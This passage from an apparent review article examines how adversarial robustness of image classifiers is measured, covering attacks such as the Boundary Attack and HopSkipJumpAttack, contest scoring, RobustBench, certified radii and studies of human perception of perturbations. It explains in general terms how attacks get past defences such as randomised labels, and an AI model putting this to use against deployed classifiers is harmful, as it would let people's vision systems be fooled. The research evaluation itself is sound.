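Distillation is a perfect defence against FGSM, which never finds an adversarial image at any distance. Against the Boundary Attack, it increases the norm by 8% on MNIST and by about half on CIFAR-10. A strict ranking would still put the distilled network first on both datasets, but Brendel and colleagues concluded that distillation had only masked the gradients, hiding them without moving the boundary far.

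On CIFAR-10, the best support for their conclusion is that the absolute size of the change stays below one grey level with or without the defence. They tested one distilled network per dataset, so the results do not show how much the score varies between networks trained the same way.

### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

The 2018 challenge at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, used the average norm as its official score. In the previous year's competition, attackers could not query the models, and the organisers considered such attacks much easier to defend against. In 2018, attacks could query each model but received only its labels. Teams could submit a model, an untargeted attack or a targeted attack. The images were 64 by 64 pixels and came from 200 classes.

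Write d(a, m, s) for the L2 distance between image s and the adversarial image that attack a found for it on model m. The scores were:

smallest(m, s) = the minimum of d(a, m, s) over the five best attacks

model score = the median of smallest(m, s) over all images

attack score = the median of d(a, m, s) over all images and the five best models

A higher score was better for a model, and a lower one was better for an attack. Suppose one attack finds distances of 3, 6 and 4 on three images and another finds 5, 2 and 4.5. Their medians are 4 and 4.5, but the smallest distances for each image are 3, 2 and 4, so the model's score is the median of those, 3. Taking the minimum for each image first gives a tighter estimate than either attack alone, because different attacks do best on different images.

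The choice of the five best attacks depended on the five best models and vice versa, so the organisers recalculated both lists during the competition. For the final ranking, they planned to test the models and attacks against one another in elimination rounds and score those that remained on 500 secret images.

Several rules affected what the score measured. An attack could make only 1,000 queries per image. If it failed to return an adversarial image, the organisers substituted a uniform grey one, so a failure counted as a large but finite distance. Models had to be deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. They also had to be stateless, classifying each image without reference to earlier ones, because otherwise a model could have memorised the original image and recognised altered copies. These two requirements excluded defences that obstruct the search by answering at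 random or by detecting a run of near-identical queries.

Brunner and colleagues, who came second in the targeted track, measured how much the score depended on the attack. They tried random perturbations against the top five models and shrank them whenever one succeeded. The median L2 distance was 11.15 with ordinary random noise and 4.28, or about 10 grey levels of RMS change, with smooth, low-frequency noise. This crude attack was good enough for the top ten of the untargeted track. In the targeted track, the Boundary Attack's median was 20.2, and adding low-frequency noise and gradients from substitute models lowered it to 9.5. The models were equally robust throughout, so their distances are hard to interpret without knowing which attacks produced them.

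The winning defence was TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe as a form of adversarial training. For an image x with the correct label y, it minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where f is the network's output, L is a loss that measures disagreement, and the maximum is over all images x′ within a set distance of x. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second penalises the network if a small perturbation can change its output, which pushes the boundary away from the training images.

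The constant λ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a fixed-budget L∞ attack rose from 27% to 51%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. An average norm alone would not show this loss of ordinary accuracy.

The TRADES paper reports that its defence came first out of about 2,000 submissions and beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The competition's official score was a median, so the official margin may have differed. Brunner and colleagues report more than 60 teams, so many of the submissions were probably repeated attempts by the same teams.

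### Six models on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran a wider range of attacks on six models:

- an undefended convolutional network (CNN);
- the same kind of network with every pixel first turned fully black or white (binary CNN);
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image;
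- an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, which had learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel in the L∞ norm;
- the authors' own model, ABS (analysis by synthesis), which learns to generate each digit and picks the digit whose generator best explains the image;
- a version of ABS with black-and-white input (binary ABS).

The table gives median L2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An image that the model mislabels without an attack counts as 0, and a failed attack counts as infinite. "Estimated" means the attack estimated gradients from the model's scores, and a dash means no result was reported.

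| Attack | CNN | Binary CNN | Nearest neighbour | Adversarially trained | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a substitute | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 3.4 | ∞ | 5.4 | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Fast gradient (L2 version of FGSM) | 1.4 | 1.4 | – | ∞ | – | – |
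| Fast gradient, estimated | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | ∞ | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 1.0 | – | 9.0 | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Iterated gradient steps | 1.1 | 1.0 | – | 4.8 | – | – |
| Iterated gradient steps, estimated | 1.1 | ∞ | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Latent Descent (designed for ABS) | – | – | – | – | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| **Smallest over all attacks** | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
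| **Accuracy at a limit of 1.5** | 8% | 3% | 53% | 35% | 39% | 80% |

Adversarial training raised the median L∞ distance from 0.08 to 0.34, but the median L2 distance only from 1.1 to 1.4. The median number of pixels an attacker had to change fell from 9 to 4. Schott and colleagues conclude that the defence works only for the norm used in training, and that in L2 the network is as easy to fool as an undefended one. That slightly overstates the L2 result, because a median of 1.4 is 27% higher than 1.1, and at an L2 limit of 1.5 the defended network kept 35% accuracy, compared with 8% for the undefended network.

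The L2 result depended heavily on label-only attacks. On the adversarially trained network, the median L2 norm was at least 3.4 for every attack that used gradients or scores, but 1.4 for the Boundary Attack and 1.9 for the Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks and then restores as many pixels as it can. The network's developers had reported a median above 5.

However, Schott and colleagues would have got a misleading ranking if they had used only the Boundary Attack. It puts binary ABS first, with a distance of 6.0, and the binary CNN second, with 3.3. When all the attacks are combined, binary ABS falls to fourth and the binary CNN to last, behind the network with no defence. No attack was best on every model. The next section explains why a distance can be too large.

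A fixed budget can also distort a ranking, because the order of two defences can depend on the limit chosen. With an L∞ limit of 0.3, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 88% and binary ABS 77%, but Schott and colleagues point out that a limit of 0.35 would strongly favour binary ABS. The adversarially trained network, which its developers had trained for the 0.3 limit, had a median of 0.34, so perturbations within 0.35 were enough to fool it on about half of the images. Binary ABS had a median of 0.44. The order also changes in L2, though the margins are small. The adversarially trained network had the higher median (1.4 against 1.3) but the lower accuracy at a limit of 1.5 (35% against 39%). Schott and colleagues prefer medians partly because they need no limit.

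Schott and colleagues looked at the perturbed digits and describe the smallest perturbations as almost imperceptible for the undefended CNN and clearly visible for the adversarially trained network. Yet the medians of 1.1 and 1.4 correspond to RMS changes of 10 and 13 grey levels, only a small difference. The description is their impression, not the result of an experiment with viewers, but it gives some reason to doubt that visibility follows from the norm.

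### How researchers rank L2 robustness now

The main public ranking is RobustBench, which sets a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. For L2 it covers CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.5, equivalent to an RMS change of 2.3 grey levels. Each model's score is its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four white-box and black-box attacks. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the lower accuracy replaces the original figure.

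As of May 2026, the L2 models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, offer for download include these:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy at an L2 limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large network trained with the help of diffusion models (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training (2024) | 95.51% | 84.33% |
| Smaller network from the same 2023 paper | 95.16% | 83.68% |
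| Lowest-ranked defence (2020) | 88.02% | 66.09% |
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.00% |

RobustBench generally admits a model only if it has usable gradients, gives deterministic answers and does not run an optimisation to classify an image. Croce and colleagues explain that defences without these properties often obstruct gradient attacks without being much more robust. ABS would probably not qualify, because it uses gradient descent to search for the best explanation of every image.

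Recent papers on defences often follow the same approach. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests a defence against score-based attacks, with L2 limits of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. It reports the attacks' success rates and query counts, but no average norm.

Fixed budgets have practical advantages. Adversarial training usually needs a maximum perturbation size, so evaluators can test a model at the size used in training. Failed attacks need no special treatment, since the image counts as correctly labelled.

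Measuring robust accuracy also takes less computation than finding the smallest perturbation. Croce and colleagues give an example in which a model labels 46 of 50 images correctly, and the first attack fools it on 19 of them. The second attack then runs only on the remaining 27 and fools the model on one more, which leaves a robust accuracy of 52%. An evaluator who wants the smallest distance has to run the second attack on all 46, because it might find a smaller perturbation even where the first one succeeded.

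Even with a fixed perturbation budget, a defence's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.43% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031, using a gradient attack with 1,000 steps. Croce and colleagues list it at 53.08% at essentially the same limit. On RobustBench's L∞ leaderboard, MeanSparse has 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack, which moves it from first place to second.

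Accuracy at a fixed budget also gives little information about other perturbation sizes. All 20 defended L2 models that Croce and colleagues list correctly classify more than half of their images at a limit of 0.5, so their median distances must all be above 0.5, but the leader's could be 0.7 or 2. An undefended network scores 0% at that limit whether the typical perturbation that fools it has a norm of 0.1 or 0.4.

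### The return of the average

Scionis and colleagues found that many models change rank when the perturbation budget changes, and they propose ranking models by their whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. They define the defence frontier as the highest accuracy that any model in the comparison reaches at each size. Their Defense Optimality Index measures how far a model's curve falls below the frontier over the full range of sizes.

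To draw the curves, they combine several minimal-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image, as the Adversarial Vision Challenge did. The attacks can use gradients, and each forward or backward pass counts as a query. With 4,000 queries, their L2 combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks.

The area under such a curve is a mean distance, so adding up the gaps between two curves is the same as comparing mean norms. A few images that are very hard to attack can dominate these means.

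Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain L2 norm, the certified radius, can change the label. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the share of copies with that label is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Researchers often rank these defences by their average certified radius, counting mislabelled images as zero. The certified radius is a lower bound on an image's true distance from the decision boundary, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

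Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this average. They found ten conference papers that customised a model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of them based that claim on the average radius alone. Progress on easy images raises the average far more than progress on hard ones. With σ at 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0, which adds about as much to the average as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on another.

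As an extreme case, they imagine a dataset with two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the images and no perturbation can ever change its label. The other is right on every image, with 90% of the noisy copies getting the correct label. Which one has the higher average radius depends on how many noisy copies the evaluator uses to estimate p:

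| Noisy copies per image | Always gives the same answer | Right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the classifier that ignores the image always wins.

Sun and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem in real training methods. On CIFAR-10, the methods with the best average radius did worse on hard images than plain training with noise. They then deliberately neglected hard images, for example by discarding them partway through training, and achieved the highest average radius so far on that dataset. They recommend publishing the distribution of p over all images instead of an average.

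## When does a larger norm mean a weaker attack and not a stronger defence?

For any image, the distance that an attack reports has two parts:

reported distance = distance to the nearest adversarial image + shortfall

The L2 norm that an attack reports is the distance to the nearest adversarial image plus a shortfall, which is the amount by which the attack missed that image. The shortfall is never negative, and usually nobody knows either amount. A defence can raise the reported norm by moving the decision boundary away from the original image, which makes the model harder to fool, or by obstructing the search, which only makes that attack worse.

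On binary ABS, one of the digit classifiers that Schott and colleagues tested, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 6.0, but other attacks brought the median down to 1.3. At least 4.7 of the 6.0 was therefore due to the Boundary Attack's failure to find smaller perturbations.

### Stopping early and getting stuck

The simplest reason an attack reports a larger norm than necessary is that it had too few queries. On an ImageNet network with no defence, the Boundary Attack's median norm for untargeted attacks was more than 13 times as large after 1,000 queries as after 20,000, so nearly all of the earlier figure came from stopping too soon. Chen and colleagues report that even HopSkipJumpAttack had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000 queries. They suspect that the number of queries it needs depends on the size of the image and the smoothness of the boundary. If so, a defence that roughens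 the boundary could raise the norm found with a fixed number of queries without moving the nearest adversarial image.

More queries don't help an attack that is stuck in a local minimum. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, ran Sign-OPT on one MNIST image from about 400 random starting points and let the runs converge. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, while those of the gradient-based Carlini–Wagner attack mostly fell between 1.41 and 1.47. Xiao and colleagues attribute Sign-OPT's wider spread to the fact that label-only attacks can move only along the boundary, while gradient attacks can also cross the regions on either side.

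The spread was much wider on a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Sign-OPT's final distances ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so two evaluators who each ran the attack once could report distances that differed by a factor of three.

To reduce this problem, Xiao and colleagues start 30 runs at once. They regularly drop the worst runs and replace them with runs in new directions that resemble the best 20% found so far. This takes about a tenth of the queries that many independent runs would need.

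### Labels that vary at random

Some defences add randomness, so the same image can get different labels. HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search takes about 15 queries on an MNIST image. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 54% chance that at least one is wrong. An early error can leave the image too far from the boundary for the probes to be informative.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect by randomly changing a share of a digit classifier's labels. The medians below use the paper's own measure of perturbation size, so only their ratios matter here.

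| Labels changed | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Changing 5% of the labels nearly quadrupled the distance between the original inputs and HopSkipJumpAttack's adversarial examples, although the underlying classifier was the same. Making each query three times and taking the majority label helped, but roughly tripled the number of queries. PopSkipJump, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed for random labels, needed only about 35% more queries than HopSkipJumpAttack and lost no accuracy.

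PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. The curve has three unknowns: its midpoint, its steepness, and a noise level that is the same everywhere. After each answer, the attack updates its estimates of all three and sends the next query where the answer should be most informative. It treats the midpoint as the boundary.

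The attack then sends enough probes to estimate the boundary's direction as accurately as HopSkipJumpAttack would without noise. If a share ε of the answers flips at random, the paper's formula implies that the number of probes must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.23 when ε is 5% and 1.56 when it is 10%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attacked several published randomised defences, each built around an ordinary deterministic network. PopSkipJump did as well against these defences as HopSkipJumpAttack did against the underlying deterministic networks, so the randomness added almost no robustness to label-only attacks.

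*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier comparison, had made randomness look more useful. It tested random self-ensemble (RSE), a defence that injects random noise into a network and averages its predictions. On CIFAR-10, RSE resisted the Boundary Attack and a second decision-based attack better than the other defences did. The paper's explanation is that random predictions make the attacks' search directions unreliable. That would make the attacks find larger perturbations than necessary, without moving the decision boundary.

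The paper shows those L2 results only as curves, but it gives median L∞ distances for attacks that use more information about the model. NES estimates gradients from the model's scores. 𝒩Attack also uses scores, but learns a distribution of perturbations that are likely to succeed. BIM takes repeated gradient steps, and against RSE it averages the gradient over the defence's randomness.

| Median L∞ distance, CIFAR-10 | RSE | Adversarially trained network |
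|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.293 | 0.048 |
| 𝒩Attack | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| BIM | 0.018 | 0.030 |

NES makes RSE look six times as robust as the adversarially trained network. BIM makes it look 40% less robust.

### HopSkipJumpAttack on defended digit classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack on three defences for MNIST. The first was defensive distillation, which tests with the Boundary Attack had already shown to be mostly gradient masking. The second was region-based classification, which draws random points from a small cube around the image, labels each with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. The third was Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded within a set distance, with the number of queries in brackets.

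| Defence | L2 limit of 3.0 | L∞ limit of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 91% (2,000) | 86% (1,000); 99% (50,000) |
| Region-based classification | 93% (2,000) | 82% (2,000) |
| Adversarial training | – | 11.0% (50,000) |

Region-based classification initially made the attack unstable. Near the boundary the vote can go either way, so the binary search often stopped in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues made the search stop earlier, once it had narrowed the crossing to a hundredth of the line. The attack then converged only slightly more slowly than on ordinary models, and with 10,000 to 50,000 queries it matched a gradient attack designed for this kind of defence.

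The high success rates rule out a large gain in robustness from the first two defences, but not a modest one. The L2 limit of 3.0 allows an RMS change of 27 grey levels on a digit, whereas Schott and colleagues fooled an undefended network on half of their images with a norm of 1.1 or less. A defence that moved the boundary 50% farther away might still have failed on most images at that limit.

With only 1,000 queries, the Boundary Attack produced no adversarial examples against any of the three defences. The attack always holds a misclassified image, so presumably none was close enough to the original to count. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that all three defences worked. With enough queries, the Boundary Attack did about as well as HopSkipJumpAttack in L2.

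The defence, rather than a weak attack, probably explains the 11.0% success rate on the adversarially trained network. BIM, which had full access to the network's gradients, succeeded on only 7.4% of images at the same L∞ limit of 0.3. Two very different attacks therefore found few adversarial images within that limit, which is good evidence that the defence had moved the boundary farther away in the L∞ norm.

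### Jagged boundaries and altered scores

A jagged decision boundary can also keep an attack from finding the smallest perturbation that works. On the harder version of the random forest that Chen and colleagues attacked, the Boundary Attack finished with a median norm of 5, but HopSkipJumpAttack reached 3, so at least 2 of the 5 was due to the weaker attack.

The two versions differed in the brightness at which a pixel turned from black to white, which was 0.5 in the harder one and 0.1 in the easier one. Over 91% of the pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, and these must change by at least 0.4 to cross the 0.5 threshold. A black pixel needs to change by only 0.1 to cross the lower threshold. With the lower threshold, HopSkipJumpAttack found adversarial images within a distance of 3 for about 96% of the digits after 1,000 queries. The higher threshold therefore probably did move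 the boundary farther from the images, whereas the jaggedness mainly hindered the Boundary Attack.

Several recent defences change only the scores a model returns. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the internal scores by a random factor before the model turns them into probabilities. If "cat" scores 4 and "dog" scores 3, a factor of 0.5 gives 2 and 1.5, and a factor of 3 gives 12 and 9. The reported confidence changes each time, which misleads an attacker who relies on it, but "cat" still has the highest score. A label-only attack that sends the same queries therefore gets the same labels and ends at the same distance as it would without the defence. The paper describes the defence as ineffective against decision-based attacks.

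In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) alter the gap between the top two scores so that an attacker can't tell whether a smaller gap means a better image or a worse one. They say their defence neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks, because the boundary stays in place. The same reasoning applies to the defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), which returns scores that point attackers in a misleading direction but preserves the top label exactly.

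Even attackers who rely on scores can partly overcome such defences. Fu and colleagues attacked an earlier defence of this type on ImageNet, switching between lowering and raising the reported gap whenever the search stalled. The defended model's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%, although the model itself had not changed.

A defence against label-only attacks has to change the model's answers near the boundary. Chen and colleagues suggest limiting queries there, or adding an "unknown" label for images the model classifies with low confidence.

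### Finding a smaller upper bound

The most direct way to check for a weak attack is to combine several attacks, as the Adversarial Vision Challenge did. Repeating one attack also helps. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) found that a single run with one setting did 15% to 19% worse than the best of five runs with eight settings each.

Another check is to plot the distance against the number of queries. If the curve is still falling when the attack stops, part of the final distance is due to the attack stopping too early. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the attack has found the smallest perturbation, because the curve also flattens when an attack is stuck in a local minimum. For example, Sign-OPT's runs on the tree model all converged, some at a distance of 0.5 and others at 1.5.

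An evaluator with access to gradients can use them to follow the boundary. The 2019 attack by Brendel and colleagues starts, like the Boundary Attack, from an image with a wrong label. It runs a binary search to the boundary and then repeatedly chooses the step δ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖x′ + δ − x‖₂ subject to b · δ = c and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r

Here x is the original image, x′ is the current one, and b is the gradient that gives the direction of the boundary at x′. The first condition keeps the image on the boundary, which the attack treats as locally flat. The second limits the step length, and the pixel values must also stay valid. In the plane example, the boundary is the line where the first coordinate is 1. An attack at (1, 2) with a maximum step length of 0.5 would move straight down this line and reach (1, 0), the nearest adversarial point, in four steps.

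Staying near the boundary helps because gradients there are more likely to be reliable. The Carlini–Wagner attack can pass through regions where a defence has made them useless. Brendel and colleagues gave it a fair chance by trying up to 96 settings, and compared the median L2 distances:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN, another gradient attack | Boundary-following attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
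| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The adversarially trained network ranks first under Carlini–Wagner, with three times the distance of the distilled one. Under the boundary-following attack, the provable defence ranks first, and the adversarially trained network is only 7% ahead of the distilled one. Carlini–Wagner's shortfall was small on the distilled network and at least 2.09 on the adversarially trained one, a difference large enough to reverse the ranking.

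*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) presents another attack that starts from a training image and moves along the boundary, and its title states a similar conclusion.

### Lower bounds and exact distances

Better attacks can only reduce the upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound, the certified radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p), but only for the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote of the underlying network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and not for the network itself. The true distance may also be much larger than this radius, because the formula uses only the noise level σ and the share of votes p.

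On a very small network, the distance to the nearest adversarial image can be computed almost exactly. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial image within a given distance or proves that there is none. They started from the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack had found and ran a binary search, using Reluplex at each step to check for a closer adversarial image. They stopped when the upper and lower bounds were within 0.001 of each other.

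Their digit classifier had three layers and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They took ten images and tried to turn each into the nine other digits, on an ordinary version of the network and an adversarially trained one. Even at this size, Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 L∞ searches on the ordinary network, and 81 on the other. (They did not test the L2 norm.) For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average distances were:

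| Average L∞ distance | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.042 | 0.18 | 4.3 |
| Exact minimum | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |

The defence had really moved the boundary, at least for this network and these images. The attack also measured the improvement almost correctly, because it overestimated the distance to the boundary by about the same proportion on both networks. An error that is proportionally similar across networks has little effect on their ranking.

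In many cases the error was larger than the average, with the exact minimum 30% or 40% below the distance the attack had found. The attack had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum, and starting it from random nearby points did not help much. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial image closer, by an average of 12.8%.

### When the bounds cannot rank two defences

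Suppose that an evaluator compares two smoothed classifiers on one image. Both use noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Share of copies with the winning label | Certified lower bound | Smallest distance any attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90% | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| Defence B | 96% | 0.88 | 1.4 |

A looks stronger when judged by the attacks, but B looks stronger when judged by the certificates. The evidence is consistent with true distances of 1.7 for A and 1.0 for B, but also with 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B. If a better attack fooled A at a distance of 0.8, that would prove B the stronger defence on this image, because B's true distance is at least 0.88. Proving A stronger would require a better certificate for A, because its current one guarantees only 0.64 and no attack can fool B at a distance below 0.88.

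The bounds also don't settle which of the two best MNIST networks in the comparison by Brendel and colleagues is more robust. The provable defence guarantees the correct label on 94.2% of images as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.1. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1 cannot change any pixel by more than that, so the network's true median L2 distance lies between 0.1 and 1.62. For the adversarially trained network, the attacks show only that the median is at most 1.15. The provable defence is probably more robust in L2, but an attack that brought its median down to 0.5 would reverse the measured order again.

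## Do people notice a perturbation more as its norm grows?

Brendel et al., Chen et al., and Schott et al. judged the visibility of their perturbations by looking at the images. Other researchers have shown perturbed images to groups of viewers and counted how many noticed a change. When a single attack makes larger perturbations, more people notice them. But when two perturbations change an image in different ways, people may notice the one with the smaller L2 norm first.

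### One attack with a rising limit

For *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi recruited paid viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each trial, a viewer saw an ImageNet photograph and an adversarial version of it in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and then said whether the two were the same or different. The team collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and measured perceptibility as the share of "different" answers.

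They ran one of their attacks with three limits on the L2 norm. The RMS changes below assume images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks.

| L2 limit (0–255) | L2 limit (0–1) | RMS change at the limit | Pairs judged different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.35 | 1.5 | 8% |
| 1,200 | 4.71 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 2,400 | 9.41 | 6.2 | 51% |

Viewers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the rate at the lowest limit is only about four percentage points higher. Laidlaw and colleagues tested six other attacks in the same way, including one that recolours the image and one that shifts its pixels slightly. For every attack, the rate rose each time they raised the limit.

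The rate at which viewers notice a perturbation does not rise in proportion to its norm. Doubling the L2 limit from 600 to 1,200 added four percentage points, and doubling it again added 39. Two attacks with the same mean norm can therefore differ in visibility. If one attack leaves a perturbation of 1,200 on every image, while another leaves 600 on two-thirds of them and 2,400 on the rest, both have a mean of 1,200. At the rates in the table, viewers would notice the perturbation in 12% of the first attack's images and 22% of the second's.

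The attack with an L∞ limit produced similar rates of 7%, 11% and 39% at limits of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. An L∞ limit also caps the RMS change at the same number of levels. If this attack used most of its allowance, its RMS changes were close to those of the L2 attack or slightly larger. The L2 norm may therefore be a fair guide for comparing two attacks that spread noise over the whole image.

Two later experiments also found that detection rises with the limit. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to say whether photographs of birds were perturbed. Each person judged 50 images: ten originals and four perturbed versions of each, with L∞ limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People did poorly at the small limits, almost always missing the faintest perturbations, but recognised more than half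 of the perturbed images at a limit of 4 and more than 80% at a limit of 8.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, instead of classifiers. They showed ten groups of viewers 50 images, half of them perturbed by the attack, and asked them to label each image as perturbed or clean. Viewers spotted 27.4% of the perturbed images at an L∞ limit of 8 and 42% at a limit of 16. They wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean images at the lower limit and 2% at the higher one, so the rise in detection is not explained by viewers answering "perturbed" more readily.

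### The same limit in different experiments

Although all three experiments agree on the direction, their detection rates at the same limit are far apart:

| L∞ limit (grey levels) | Laidlaw and colleagues | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | more than half | – |
| 8 | 39% | over 80% | 27% |
| 16 | – | – | 42% |

Viewing conditions probably explain part of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues gave people one second per image, whereas Redgrave and Czajka mention no time limit and gave their participants a little training. They showed them two clean images, one beside a heavily perturbed image and the other beside a barely perturbed one. Participants could also learn during the survey, since they saw every bird five times.

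The mix of images also matters. Four out of five images in the bird survey were perturbed, so a participant who answered "perturbed" whenever in doubt would have scored well on them. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, only half were perturbed, and viewers very rarely flagged a clean image, which suggests that they answered "perturbed" only when fairly sure.

The perturbations also differed. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked classifiers that they had trained to resist the attack being used, while Zhao and colleagues built their images on substitute models. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the gap comes from the viewers and how much from the attacks. Even so, a statement such as "a change of 8 grey levels is invisible" means little unless the reader knows who looked, for how long and at what kind of perturbation.

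### Ten ways to change a photograph

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used norms of the pixel changes in their attacks. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

To test the assumption, the team measured just-noticeable differences (JNDs), the smallest changes from the original that an observer can see. If the L2 norm measured visibility, all just-noticeable perturbations of a photograph would have about the same L2 norm, whatever kind of change they made.

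The experiment used 299-by-299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each changed in ten ways. Eight of the changes were artificial. They brightened dark pixel values and darkened bright ones, all by the same number of grey levels. Some changed a single value, others changed 288 values, and others changed a large square or the whole image. They also differed in the colour channels changed (only red or all three) and in the arrangement of the changed pixels (in a rectangle, in scattered dots or over the animal's eyes).

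The other two changes came from gradient attacks on the Inception-v3 network, FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps within a limit. Sen and colleagues kept each perturbation's pattern fixed and varied only its strength.

Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, without knowing what kind of change it was. They submitted the image when it first looked different from the original, which they had to remember but could step back to at any point. They could give up if an artificial change was still invisible at 128 grey levels, and many did when only one value changed.

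The researchers enrolled 68 people through Mechanical Turk. Four of the 34 trials were checks, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20. The researchers analyzed data only from the 42 people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four checks.

On the macaw, the median L2 norm at the just-noticeable point was about 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for the change to the whole image. These norms correspond to RMS changes of 2.0 and 8.5 grey levels. Participants therefore found the two perturbations equally hard to see when the whole-image change had more than four times the norm of the PGD perturbation. If both sets of norms came from the same distribution, a difference this large would have a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁶.

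For the artificial changes, the L2 norm is the number of grey levels times the square root of the number of values changed. Applying this to other medians in the paper gives the following norms. (For FGSM, the paper gives a sum of absolute changes, which sets only a minimum for the L2 norm.)

| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Just-noticeable change per value | L2 norm (0–255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
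| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all channels | 288 | 31 | 526 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 976 |
| Panda | Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 |
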